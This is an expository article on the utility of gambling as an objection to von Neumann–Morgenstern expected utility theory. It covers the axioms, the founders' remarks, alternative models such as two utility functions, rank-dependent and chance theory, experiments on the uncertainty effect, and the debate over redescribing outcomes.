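# The utility of gambling as an objection to von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility theory

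## What is the utility of gambling, and why does expected utility theory exclude it?

The utility of gambling is the value, positive or negative, that someone places on facing a risk for its own sake, apart from the value of its possible outcomes. It may be positive for a racegoer who knows that bets lose money on average but still bets a little on a horse. It may be negative for a patient who hates suspense and would give something up just to have a matter settled. In 1890, Alfred Marshall dismissed the pleasures of gambling as "impure", arguing that they breed a restless, feverish character. According to *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004), economists up to 1944 regarded the utility of gambling as the main reason people depart from expected utility.

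Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under risk. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent chooses the option with the largest sum. Daniel Bernoulli used the idea in 1738 to explain why nobody pays much for a coin-tossing game whose average payout is infinite. His explanation was that extra money matters less to people as they get richer. But he gave no general reason why utilities should combine with probabilities in this way. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, where they derived the formula from a short list of axioms about preference. Two pages after the axioms, they remarked that the resulting theory excludes a utility of gambling.

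### Lotteries, axioms and the theorem

A lottery (or gamble) is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. A sure outcome is a lottery that yields one outcome with probability 1. The mixture αL + (1 − α)M means running lottery L with probability α and lottery M otherwise. In their modern form, the axioms are four conditions on an agent's preferences among lotteries. Mongin (1997), in *Expected Utility Theory*, gives them in much the same way but counts completeness and transitivity as one.

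- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds L at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, finds L at least as good as N.
- Continuity: if L is better than M and M better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M, and some other mixture of L and N is worse than M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M if and only if αL + (1 − α)N is at least as good as αM + (1 − α)N, for every third lottery N and every α strictly between 0 and 1.

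The independence axiom is mainly responsible for excluding the utility of gambling. The usual defence of the axiom is that if N comes up, the agent gets N whichever mixture she chose, and if N does not come up, she faces L or M exactly as before. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a similar reason for a related axiom. They argued that the outcomes of a gamble are mutually exclusive, so the $100 that comes with heads never arrives together with the $0 that comes with tails, and neither can make the other better or worse. This is a good argument about prizes, but a weaker one about suspense, because people feel suspense before the coin lands, when both results are still possible.

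The theorem states that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale. The theorem does not imply that the agent actually calculates expected utilities.

A sketch of the proof for a finite set of outcomes shows where the theory excludes a taste for gambling. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. For any outcome x in between, continuity guarantees some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x for sure and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility u(x) is defined as that p. If a lottery yields each outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, independence allows each outcome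 to be replaced with its matching best-or-worst lottery without changing how the agent ranks the whole. The result is a lottery over lotteries. Multiplying out the probabilities reduces it to a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes, in which the best has probability Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). Since the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, the agent ranks lotteries by that sum.

The proof replaces sure outcomes with gambles inside a larger gamble, then treats the two rounds of chance as one. Someone who cares about risk itself could object to either step.

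### Risk aversion is a different thing

Expected utility theory can explain why people turn down bets. Suppose that for some agent u($0) = 0, u($50) = 0.7 and u($100) = 1. She prefers a sure $50, with a utility of 0.7, to a coin flip for $100, with an expected utility of 0.5, although the average payout is the same. This is because the first $50 adds 0.7 to her utility and the second adds only 0.3. In this theory, risk aversion is the concave shape of her utility curve over money, and the explanation makes no reference to how she feels about risk. If the curve were convex, she would seek out bets, again purely because of how she values the prizes.

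Roulette provides a clearer example of the utility of gambling. Diecidue and colleagues describe players who bet equal amounts on odd and even at the same time. If the ball lands on any number from 1 to 36, they get back exactly what they staked. If it lands on zero, which counts as neither odd nor even, they lose both bets. Since they can't win money, not betting has the higher expected utility for anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever the shape of their utility function. Some of these players may not have thought this through. Those who have, and who bet anyway with nothing else to gain, are paying for the gambling itself.

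Risk aversion and a utility of gambling also behave differently close to certainty. When a lottery's outcomes are all nearly equal in utility, expected utility theory values it at nearly the same level as a sure outcome, and risk aversion fades out smoothly. A utility of gambling, as Diecidue and colleagues model it, appears abruptly, because moving from a sure outcome to even a slight risk triggers new emotions and a different way of evaluating the option. They find this psychologically plausible, and it fits the way people talk about a "sure thing". Economists have not always kept the two apart. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, the game theorist Harsanyi (1987) thought that the founders had made it very clear that their theory disregards the utility or disutility of the act of gambling itself, but that later writers had still often misinterpreted its utility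 functions.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote

In section 3.7.1 (p. 28), after laying out their axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern ask, "Have we not shown too much?" Economists had long disputed whether people do or should value prospects by mathematical expectation, yet the expectation formula followed from axioms that looked harmless. Von Neumann and Morgenstern consider whether the axioms had introduced it "in some oblique way". Specifically, they ask whether an individual might have a positive or negative utility of the mere act of "taking a chance", which the use of mathematical expectation "obliterates".

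Their reply is a little uncomfortable. They deny that the axioms try to avoid the possibility, and they consider the axiom that comes closest to excluding it, (3:C:b), plausible and legitimate, at least until economists have "a much more refined system of psychology". But they also grant that they have practically defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Since the axioms guarantee that such a thing exists, they conclude that a "specific utility of gambling" cannot "be formulated free of contradiction on this level". In a footnote they admit that this conclusion may sound paradoxical, but predict that anybody who has seriously tried to axiomatize the concept will agree with it.

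The remark about definition matters most because the theorist infers utility from choices among gambles, rather than measuring satisfaction beforehand and then averaging it. If the agent's choices obey the axioms, her utilities therefore already reflect whatever she feels about gambling. "This level" most naturally means the level at which an option consists only of outcomes and probabilities. That leaves open whether a richer description, one that included how an outcome came about, could account for the pleasure of gambling.

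The second edition of 1947 added an appendix with the full proof, in which von Neumann and Morgenstern discuss the utility of gambling more definitely (pages 629 and 632). They identify (3:C:b), the rule for combining successive chances, as the critical axiom, and think it plausible that a specific utility or disutility of gambling can exist only if that rule is dropped. They hope that someone will find a modified system that is mathematically complete and has room for such a utility, though they expect the mathematics to be hard. They seem to be acknowledging a limit of their theory rather than judging gamblers irrational.

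Diecidue and colleagues speculate that, in using the word "contradiction", von Neumann and Morgenstern may have foreseen a problem in later models, which violated stochastic dominance (the requirement that replacing an outcome of a lottery with a better one never makes the lottery worse). This is possible, but the appendix favours a simpler reading, in which the utility of gambling conflicts with the combining rule. Royden, Suppes and Walsh, at Stanford, did not take the passage on page 28 as proof that there was nothing to measure. They quoted it at the start of *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, which describes an experiment meant to measure an individual's utility of gambling and predict that person's later choices from it.

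### The contradiction in numbers

The simplest way to put a love of gambling into the theory is to add a term for it. Fishburn's *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling* adds a utility-of-gambling term to a gamble's expected utility whenever the agent compares the gamble with a sure thing. For example, let u($0) = 0, u($50) = 0.5 and u($100) = 1, so that the utility curve is straight and there is no risk aversion. Suppose also that every real gamble gets a flat bonus of 0.1.

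| Option | Expected utility | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 for sure | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Coin flip: $100 or $0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Half chance of $50, otherwise $0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Quarter chance of $100, otherwise $0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The agent prefers the coin flip to the sure $50, by 0.60 to 0.50. If each is mixed half-and-half with $0, the sure $50 becomes a half chance of $50 and the coin flip becomes a quarter chance of $100. Both are now worth 0.35, so the agent is indifferent between them, but independence requires the original preference to survive the mixing. It disappears because only the coin flip was a gamble before the mixing, while both options are gambles afterwards, so the bonus applies to both and cancels out.

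A less crude bonus than the flat one would still violate independence. The flat bonus also violates continuity. If $5 has a utility of 0.05, then every gamble between $100 and $0, however slim the chance of winning, is worth more than 0.1 and beats the sure $5. A bonus that shrinks as the risk shrinks avoids this. Suppose the bonus is 0.4 × p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning the prize. The coin flip still gets a bonus of 0.1 and beats the sure $50. But after mixing, the half chance of $50 is worth 0.35 and the quarter chance of $100 only 0.325, so the preference now reverses.

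Changing the formula for the bonus will not help. If the total value of a lottery, bonus included, is an expectation (a probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes), then the bonus must be one too, because it is the difference between that total and expected utility, which is also an expectation. But the bonus on every sure outcome is zero, so its average over the outcomes of any lottery is also zero. The one exception arises because we can infer from choices only how an agent ranks lotteries. The total might not be an expectation itself but still rank lotteries in the same order as the expectation of some other function, w. Then w is the agent's utility function by the theorem's own standard, and the apparent taste for risk is curvature in w.

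This gives the word "contradiction" an observable meaning. Suppose an economist who doesn't know about the flat bonus tries to measure the agent's utility for $50. He offers her a choice between $50 for sure and various chances of $100, and finds her indifferent at 40 per cent (0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5). He concludes that u($50) = 0.4 and that her utility curve is risk-loving. If that were right, she would be indifferent between a half chance of $50 and a 20 per cent chance of $100. But she prefers the half chance of $50, which she values at 0.35, to the chance of $100, which she values at 0.30. No single utility for $50 fits all her choices, because she acts as though it were 0.5 when comparing gambles with each other and 0.4 when comparing gambles with sure things.

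### Reduction in 1944, independence now

The coin-flip example showed the conflict as a failure of independence, while the 1947 appendix attributes the same conflict to (3:C:b), the rule for successive chances. Independence is not among the 1944 axioms, which Mongin calls a "curious historical fact", given how much discussion the axiom later provoked. Derivations of the expected utility formula from conditions on preference, in the style that is now standard, came only in the early 1950s, first from Jacob Marschak and then from I. N. Herstein and John Milnor.

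In the 1944 system independence is hidden in the notation. The letters u and v there stand for "abstract utilities" rather than for lotteries, and of any two utilities either one is greater or they are equal. Two options between which the agent is indifferent therefore count as one and the same utility. Since the operation of combining applies to utilities, an agent may always exchange one option for another of equal standing inside a gamble, and nobody needs an axiom to say so. The arithmetic of successive chances does need one, and this is (3:C:b):

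α(βu + (1 − β)v) + (1 − α)v = γu + (1 − γ)v, where γ = αβ.

The agent is indifferent between two rounds of chance and a single round with the same final probabilities. Later writers call this the reduction of compound lotteries.

Let u be the utility of $100, v the utility of $0, and α and β both one half. The inner gamble is the coin flip, which our agent values at 0.6, the same as a sure outcome worth 0.6. A half chance of that flip has an expected utility of 0.3, and the bonus brings its value to 0.40. The right-hand side of the equation is a quarter chance of $100 in one draw, worth 0.35. Reduction fails because the two sides differ by 0.05, which is the bonus on the inner coin flip multiplied by the one-half chance of reaching it. Independence, however, now holds in this example, because the agent still prefers the two-stage version of the coin flip (0.40) to the half chance of $50 (0.35),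 just as it preferred the coin flip to the sure $50.

A modern theorist cannot describe the agent in this way. In current textbooks, a lottery is a list of outcomes with their final probabilities, so the two-stage gamble and the one-draw gamble are the same object and must have the same value. As Mongin notes, the standard formalization satisfies the compound-lottery axiom automatically. Since the value is 0.35 either way, the tie returns, and the theorist attributes the violation to the independence axiom.

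Which axiom fails thus depends partly on how the theory is formulated. But the compound-lottery axiom does make an assumption about people, namely that they don't care how many stages a gamble has if the overall odds are the same. Mongin points out that this axiom has definite empirical content, and that theorists now hold it responsible for some violations of expected utility. A gambler can calculate the odds correctly and still prefer two spins of the wheel to one.

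## Can a utility of gambling be modelled, and at what price?

Dropping the reduction of compound lotteries does not help to model someone who enjoys a single spin of the wheel, which is a one-stage lottery. Diecidue and colleagues therefore study how a taste or distaste for gambling affects choices among one-stage lotteries. They use two utility functions, one for gambles and one for sure things. The drawback is that an agent with two such functions will sometimes choose an option that is plainly worse than another on offer.

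### A cost that fits anything

Informal talk about the utility of gambling usually amounts to the following. The agent compares a sure outcome x with a gamble P. She values each in the ordinary way, at W(x) and W(P), and then charges the gamble a cost C(x,P) simply because it is a gamble. She finds x at least as good as P exactly when

W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x,P).

C is positive for someone who hates suspense and negative for someone who enjoys gambling. Diecidue and colleagues take W to be expected utility, so C must account for every departure from the standard theory.

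As it stands, the formula is empty because it can fit any list of choices between sure outcomes and gambles. We can set C(x,P) to W(P) − W(x) + 1 wherever the agent chose x, to W(P) − W(x) − 1 wherever she chose P, and to W(P) − W(x) wherever she was indifferent. The inequality then reproduces the whole list, even if her preferences are circular. The psychologist Amos Tversky probably had this in mind when he complained in 1967 that the approach "does not yield testable predictions".

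If the cost depends only on the gamble, each gamble has a fixed value, W(P) − C(P), which rules out cyclic preferences. But if C can vary freely between gambles, the formula still fits almost any transitive preferences. Diecidue and colleagues instead make the cost depend on the sure outcome, so that certainty carries a bonus (or a penalty, for people who like risk). They admit that "utility of certainty" would be a more accurate name. Fishburn began with a cost that depends on the gamble, but his other assumptions make his model a special case of theirs.

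### Two utility functions

In the resulting model, the value of a gamble is the expectation of a function u, Σ pᵢu(xᵢ), and the value of a sure outcome x is v(x), where v is a separate function. The agent dislikes gambling if v lies above u and enjoys it if v lies below u.

The axioms change very little. Preferences must still be complete and transitive, and a continuity condition that treats sure outcomes separately must hold. Independence applies only when all three lotteries are real gambles. Mixing gambles with gambles never produces a sure thing, so the agent's feelings about risk affect both sides of the comparison before and after the mixing. Diecidue and colleagues prove that preferences meet these conditions exactly when some u and v represent them. Fishburn had already restricted independence to gambles in 1980, and Ulrich Schmidt, one of the three authors, had published a narrower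 version of the model in 1998, called the "certainty effect".

The model is testable because choices can reveal both functions. Choices among gambles alone give u, and v(x) is the expected u of a gamble that the agent likes exactly as much as x. This explains why no single utility for $50 fitted the choices of the agent with the flat bonus. The economist was treating two functions as one, when u($50) is 0.5 and v($50) is 0.4.

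### Why stochastic dominance rules it out

Stochastic dominance requires that improving an outcome never makes a lottery worse for the agent. Diecidue and colleagues show that an agent who fits their model satisfies this requirement only if v and u can be the same function. In that case, she is an ordinary expected utility maximizer with no utility of gambling.

The proof is short. Take an outcome x, and suppose that some outcome y is better. Consider a gamble that yields y with a small probability p and x otherwise. It can only turn out as well as x or better, so by dominance it is worth at least as much as x for sure:

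p·u(y) + (1 − p)·u(x) ≥ v(x).

This holds however small p is. As p approaches zero, the left-hand side approaches u(x), so u(x) cannot be less than v(x). Now suppose a gamble yields some outcome z, which is worse than x, with a small probability and x otherwise. This gamble can be worth no more than getting x for certain, so the same reasoning shows that u(x) cannot be greater than v(x). Therefore u(x) = v(x) whenever there is both a better outcome than x and a worse one.

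Only half of the argument applies to the best and worst outcomes. At the best outcome, v could still exceed u, but the excess would never affect a choice, because the best outcome for sure already beats every gamble with some chance of a worse one. Lowering v to u there therefore changes no preference, and neither does raising v to u at the worst outcome.

The agent with the flat bonus illustrates the violation. She values a certain $50 at 0.50, but she values a 99 per cent chance of $50, and otherwise nothing, at 0.595, which is its expected utility of 0.495 plus the bonus of 0.10. She would therefore give up a certain $50 for a slightly uncertain one. If she disliked gambling by the same amount, she would make the opposite mistake and choose a certain $50 over a gamble that pays $100 with a 10 per cent chance and $50 otherwise, because she would value the gamble at 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45.

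Replacing expected utility with a more flexible theory of gambles does not help. Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, two leading alternatives, let people give unlikely outcomes more or less weight than their probabilities. But the proof requires only that the value of a gamble approaches u(x) as x becomes almost certain. Both theories meet that condition if the decision weights rise with probability and do not jump at 0 or 1.

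A smoother taste for gambling can respect dominance, but choices may not reveal it. Suppose a chance p of winning a prize with utility a, and nothing otherwise, earns a bonus of 0.4ap(1 − p). The bonus grows with the prize and shrinks to nothing as the outcome becomes certain. The gamble's total value is then a(1.4p − 0.4p²), which rises with both the prize and the chance of winning, so preferences among these gambles respect dominance. But rank-dependent utility assigns the gamble the same value for someone who treats a chance p as 1.4p − 0.4p². Choices among these gambles therefore can't show whether someone enjoys the risk or is merely optimistic.

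The theorem also assumes that an outcome that is better when certain is also better as part of a gamble, which can be false. Diecidue and colleagues cite a study in which participants preferred certain death to a severely impaired state after a stroke, but preferred the impaired state when each was a 25 per cent risk alongside a 75 per cent chance of full recovery. With such preferences, there is no natural way to define stochastic dominance. For money, more is better in either setting, so the theorem can't be avoided by rejecting this assumption.

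### What the second function buys

The model's main attraction is that it explains the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In an example from Diecidue and colleagues, an agent has $10,000 in the bank. She values a sure gain of x dollars at v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000), but she values the same gain 5 per cent less when it is a possible outcome of a gamble, so u(x) = 0.95v(x).

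| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.59 |
| 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.48 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | 4.49 |
| $1 million for sure | 4.62 |

Replacing an 89 per cent chance of nothing with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million in each upper option gives the lower pair. Since the change is the same in both options, independence requires the agent to choose the one with a chance of $5 million in both pairs or in neither. She chooses it in the upper pair but chooses the safe option in the lower one, as many people do in experiments. She switches because of the 5 per cent markdown, without which the gamble in the lower pair would be worth 4.73 and she would take it.

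But the same markdown applies to her other choices. She might be offered either $1 million for sure or a gamble that pays $1 million with a 90 per cent chance and $5 million with a 10 per cent chance. The gamble is worth 4.54 to her and the sure million 4.62, so she turns down a free chance of another $4 million. This choice is very hard to believe, unlike her Allais choices, which are easy to sympathize with.

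The roulette players who bet on odd and even at once violate dominance, and a model of their behaviour needs to explain why. Take a player with v(x) = x and u(x) = x + 1, so that gambling is worth a dollar to her whatever the result. If she stakes X on each and the chance of zero is 1/37, playing is worth 1 − 2X/37 to her and not playing is worth 0, so she plays whenever X is below $18.50. At $5 on each, she loses 27 cents on average and gets a dollar's worth of enjoyment. The model describes these players well, including their choice of a dominated option.

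### Other ways to pay

One could give up transitivity instead. Bleichrodt and Schmidt, in *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect*, also use two utility functions, but the agent applies the same one to both options in any comparison. The agent uses v if either option is a sure thing and u if both are gambles. Because no comparison mixes the two functions, the model satisfies dominance as long as they rank outcomes in the same order.

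In Bleichrodt and Schmidt's model, an agent's preferences can form a cycle. Let u(x) = x and v(x) = √x. Gamble P pays $100 or nothing at even odds, gamble Q pays $81 or $9 at even odds, and the sure outcome is $30. To compare the two gambles, the agent uses u and prefers P, by 50 to 45. To compare either gamble with the sure $30, she uses v. She then prefers Q to the $30, by 6 to about 5.5, and the $30 to P, by about 5.5 to 5. She therefore prefers P to Q, Q to $30, and $30 to P. Bleichrodt and Schmidt prove that their model, too, reduces to expected utility if one requires transitivity as well as a common ranking of outcomes.

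Bleichrodt and Schmidt defend accepting intransitivity to avoid violations of dominance as more realistic psychology. People do choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see, but the two-function model of Diecidue and colleagues predicts that they will do so even when it is obvious, as with the free chance of $4 million. Bleichrodt and Schmidt also point to experiments in which intransitive choices of the kind they predict were common. Schmidt later became less confident, and in *Chance Theory* (2013) he and Zank object that the cycles in the experimental literature run in the opposite direction.

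Their own proposal keeps both dominance and transitivity. It splits a lottery into its worst outcome, m, which the agent is sure to get, and the chance of something more:

value = v(m) + Σ pᵢu(xᵢ − m).

Adding a slight chance of a better outcome raises a lottery's value only slightly. A slight chance of a worse one can lower it suddenly, because it lowers m, but this doesn't violate dominance. Schmidt and Zank can therefore keep the special status of certainty and explain the Allais choices without either problem. However, their model can't explain gambling. To preserve dominance, they have to require v to be at least as steep as u, which means the agent always prefers receiving a lottery's average payout for sure to playing the lottery. She therefore refuses all fair bets, as well as unfavourable ones such as roulette.

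The economist John Conlisk took a more modest approach in *The Utility of Gambling* (1993), adding a small positive value for gambling that can tip a decision over small stakes but hardly matters when the stakes are large. This accounts for people who take small gambles and avoid big ones. The added value can still lead someone to choose a dominated bet, but it limits how much she will pay to gamble. It cannot explain the Allais choices, because that would require a dislike of gambling.

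R. Duncan Luce and three co-authors made the value of gambling depend on how uncertain the gamble is. In *Utility of gambling I* (2008), they derive a utility term plus a separate term that depends on the events and the weights the agent gives them. When the probabilities are known, as in *Utility of gambling II* (2008), the extra term is an entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is zero for a sure thing and highest when all results are equally likely. This seems a natural way to measure suspense, and it removes the jump at certainty, but it does not by itself restore dominance. Suppose that the utility term is an ordinary expectation and each bit of entropy is worth 0.1, so that a coin flip again earns a bonus of 0.1. A 99 per cent chance of $50 has about 0.08 bits of entropy and is worth 0.495 + 0.008 = 0.503, still more than the 0.5 for a sure $50. Entropy rises so steeply from zero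 that a small enough risk of loss always increases the bonus by more than it reduces the expected utility.

Finally, the disutility of gambling may come from ordinary inconvenience. Diecidue and colleagues mention a gamble that requires a contract, when one could just take the sure outcome, and a person who would rather settle her plans than think about small, uncertain gains. Someone who turns down a dominating gamble for these reasons is not making a mistake. She violates dominance only in a narrow sense, because the listed prizes don't include the inconvenience of gambling.

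### Do people value a lottery below its worst prize?

If u lies far enough below v, a lottery that pays either $50 or $100 is worth less than $50. This cannot happen in expected utility theory or prospect theory, or in Schmidt and Zank's formula, which never values a lottery below its worst outcome. Gneezy, List and Wu's *The Uncertainty Effect* (2006) reported that it does happen. People were willing to pay $26.10 on average for a $50 bookshop gift certificate, while others would pay only $16.12 for a lottery with an even chance of a $50 or a $100 certificate. Each person saw only one of the two offers, so nobody had to turn down an obviously better option.

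Simonsohn (2008), in *Direct-Risk-Aversion*, considered three explanations for why people value a lottery below its worst prize: knowing about the $100 prize makes the $50 one look worse, people misunderstand the instructions, or they dislike uncertainty. The effect persisted when the people pricing a guaranteed $50 certificate also knew about the $100 one. In a second experiment, most participants understood the instructions. They valued lotteries at 66 per cent of the worst prize, and at least 62 per cent of people showed the effect. Simonsohn concluded that they had an "actual distaste for uncertainty", which is a negative utility of gambling.

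The original results do not fit the two-function model very well. In that model, the shortfall should be greatest when the chance of the $100 certificate is smallest, because there is then least to offset the dislike of risk. But when Gneezy and colleagues varied the odds in a hypothetical pricing task, the effect appeared only between 40:60 and 60:40. The results of a 2008 web experiment by Doron Sonsino were closer to the prediction. People who had already priced both prizes valued a lottery below either one in almost 12 per cent of cases, and did so more often when the better prize was less likely.

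Other researchers suspected that the wording caused the effect. For *How certain is the uncertainty effect?* (2009), Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues ran an experiment in Prague that replaced the verbal description with a bag. The experimenter put two certificates in it, one worth twice as much as the other, and showed how a participant would draw one. With real money at stake, people offered 84 per cent of the lower face value for a draw and 63 per cent for the lower certificate on its own, which reversed the effect. Rydval and colleagues do not attribute this to the bag alone, since the certificates, the language and the students were different too. But Yang, Vosgerau and Loewenstein also found an effect of wording. Buyers offered much less for the same risky prospect when it was called a "lottery ticket" or "coin flip" than when it was called a "gift certificate" or "voucher", though sellers'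 prices did not depend on the name.

Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016) made the most damaging challenge in *When Risk is Weird*. They noticed that the risky offers in these studies were also strange. Shops do not sell coin flips for gift cards, and a buyer may reasonably wonder what the catch is. So they built offers that were strange but carried no risk, such as paying to open a locked box and choose one of two clearly labelled $50 gift cards for different shops. In three studies of this kind, people offered $28.39 on average for the strange but riskless purchase and $25.60 when they could not tell which card they would get. In the two studies that also offered the cards for ordinary sale, people offered $39.37 even for the less popular card, so most of the drop came from the strangeness.

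They then repeated the test in a laboratory, where one participant in twenty had to act on the price they gave. People offered $38.70 for a $50 Amazon card, $30.47 for the chance to take the same card from a locked box, and $39.24 for a box in which the card might be worth $50 or $100. Adding the possible $100 raised the price offered for the box by nearly $9, not far short of what someone indifferent to risk would have paid, so risk did not reduce the box's value.

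The way people are asked may also matter. Moon and Nelson (2015), in *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, found the apparent dislike of risk when people named a price, but not when they expressed their preferences in other ways. Pricing cannot fully explain the effect, though, because Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, found it in choices. Offered $25 in cash or a $50 Amazon card, 36.5 per cent of their first sample took the cash. When the alternative was a lottery between a $50 and a $100 card, 61.5 per cent took the cash. A sentence assuring people that they would get at least the $50 card reduced this to 44.7 per cent. In a second sample, the effect vanished when people read that 50 of every 100 players win the $50 card and the other 50 the $100 card. It also vanished when people chose their actual bonus, though only cents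 were at stake.

Confusion and suspicion therefore explain most of the effect, and perhaps all of it. People may still have a milder dislike of risk, since they could find a lottery between $50 and $100 much less appealing because of the risk and still value it more than the $50 prize alone. The experiments are also consistent with some people enjoying gambling. Mislavsky and Simonsohn cite a study in which shoppers preferred a 10 per cent chance of getting an item free to a certain 10 per cent discount.

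They also acknowledge that their design lacked an offer that was risky without being strange. Such an offer is hard to construct, because where people expect risk, its absence looks odd. People asked to rate a coin flip that paid the same prize on heads and tails found it stranger than one with something at stake.

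## Can the value of gambling be counted as part of the outcome or the process?

The models so far describe an option only by its prizes and their probabilities. A gambler might object that this leaves out the gambling itself, which is what she is paying for. We could count the gamble as part of the outcome, so that $100 won in a gamble and $100 received as a gift are different outcomes. We could also leave the outcomes alone and value the process of reaching them separately.

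### Putting the gamble into the outcome

If the agent with the flat bonus assigns a utility of 1.1 to $100 won in a gamble, 0.1 to winning nothing in a gamble, and 0.5 to a sure $50, the coin flip has an ordinary expected utility of 0.6, without a separate bonus. She also no longer violates dominance by giving up a certain $50 for a 99 per cent chance of $50, because $50 won in a gamble is worth 0.6 to her, more than a sure $50.

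The argument for describing outcomes this way is that they should include whatever the agent cares about, and some agents care about risk. *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling* (Le Menestrel, 2001) cites Peter Hammond for the view that consequences can cover everything, including process. Wolfgang Schwarz defends a similar view in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, and distinguishes a dislike of risk from a fear of disappointment. For example, a dying person choosing a lottery for her children may want the safe option even if the draw will take place after her death and the children will never hear of it. Nobody would be disappointed, so the outcome has to include the fact that she took an avoidable risk to reflect her preference.

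To settle how finely to divide outcomes, John Broome proposes distinguishing two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin discuss this proposal at length in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2021).

### Prizes that nobody can have for certain

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the agent to have preferences among all lotteries over the outcomes, including the lottery that yields a given outcome with probability 1. Le Menestrel applies this requirement to a million with the attribute "gambling". The attribute implies that the money was uncertain, so a sure million with that attribute cannot exist, and no choice could reveal how someone ranks it. Conversely, an outcome with the attribute "not gambling" cannot be a prize in a lottery, because it would then be part of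 a gamble.

Both gaps break the proof, which compares each sure outcome with a gamble and then substitutes one for the other. Money won in a gamble cannot be compared in this way, and money received as a gift cannot be substituted. One could still measure both kinds of utility under the weaker axioms of Diecidue and colleagues, but the redescription would then be their two-function model in different notation.

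Andrew Critch (2010) ran into the same problem in *VNM expected utility theory*, a LessWrong post written under the name Academian. A parent is indifferent between her son getting a car and her daughter getting it. By independence, she must also be indifferent between tossing a coin for it and giving it to either child outright, since the toss only mixes two options that she ranks equally. But she might prefer the toss because it is fairer. Critch's natural fix is to count "the son gets the car by a coin toss" as a slightly better outcome than "the son gets the car", and likewise for the daughter. Critch then admits that this undermines the theorem, which assumes that the agent does not care about the source of the probabilities. Schwarz's textbook explains why, using a similar case of a mother with a treat to give. To measure her utilities, we would have to ask her about a lottery between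 two outcomes that do not come about by chance, which is impossible.

Critch prefers to read indifference as the lack of a strong preference. The parent may then favour the coin toss, as long as she would not sacrifice anything important for it. She could not, for example, prefer a toss with a 2 per cent chance that neither child gets a car. This reading lets a taste for chance break ties, but it does not cover the roulette player, who pays to gamble.

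In a note, Critch considers a person who faces extinction and would rather not know whether it will come by nuclear war or by asteroid. Critch thinks it would be a "normative step backward" to count an agent who prefers uncertainty in itself as rational. The note gives no argument for this. Perhaps the parent differs from such an agent in having a further reason for wanting the toss, which is fairness. But it is not obvious why gamblers should need a further reason when people who enjoy music or spicy food don't.

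### A label for every lottery

Redescribing outcomes could also make the theory empty. Suppose we label every prize with the lottery it came from, so that "$100 from L" and "$100 from M" are different outcomes. If numbers can represent an agent's ranking of lotteries, we can use each lottery's number as the utility of all its prizes. The expected utility of each lottery is then its number, whatever the probabilities, so an agent with any such ranking maximizes expected utility.

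If the labels also mention what else was on offer, we can use them to justify choices that no ranking of the original options would produce. In an example of Amartya Sen's that Baccelli and Mongin discuss, a guest takes the middle-sized of three slices of cake, but takes the smaller one when only the two smaller slices are on the plate. Her choices are consistent if we describe the slices as "largest" and "next to largest", because she is politely avoiding the largest. This redescription is reasonable, but we could invent a similar one for anybody's choices. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that, with such flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints the theory becomes empty, both as a description and as a norm.

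Schwarz replies that few scientific theories make predictions without background assumptions. We can safely assume that players in a chess championship want to win, and on that assumption expected utility theory rules out some moves. The theory also restricts preferences in many ways even if all gambles share a single label. Someone who prefers an 80 per cent chance of $50 to a 50 per cent chance of $100 must still prefer a 40 per cent chance of $50 to a 25 per cent chance of $100, because all four options are gambles and so have the same label.

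Broome's rule does not settle whether to allow even this one label, because the answer depends on whether it is rational to care about risk, which is what Critch and the gambler disagree about. James Dreier objected that the rule could also let us excuse someone by crediting her with a preference she doesn't have. He would distinguish outcomes only where the agent prefers one to the other, and would find out by asking her. Baccelli and Mongin think this might work for the polite guest, but doubt that someone who makes the Allais choices could say whether she divides outcomes as the theorist does. A roulette player who says she plays for fun seems an easier case.

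Attempts to explain the Allais choices by redescribing the outcomes usually add a label for regret or disappointment, not for gambling. Winning nothing is supposed to feel worse when $1 million was almost certain than when nothing was the likely result anyway. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, argue that this label conflicts with the reduction of compound lotteries. Suppose there is an 11 per cent chance of reaching a second draw, which pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. In one version of the gamble the remaining 89 per cent chance pays $1 million, and in the other it pays nothing. Multiplying out the probabilities gives the two Allais gambles with a $5 million prize. But a player who loses in the second draw has just missed $5 million in both versions, and the 89 per cent chance has already been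 ruled out, so she should be equally disappointed in both. The argument is less convincing for regret, because she turned down a sure $1 million in only one version. If the argument succeeds, one must give up either the label or reduction, which is the assumption that von Neumann and Morgenstern expected a utility of gambling to violate.

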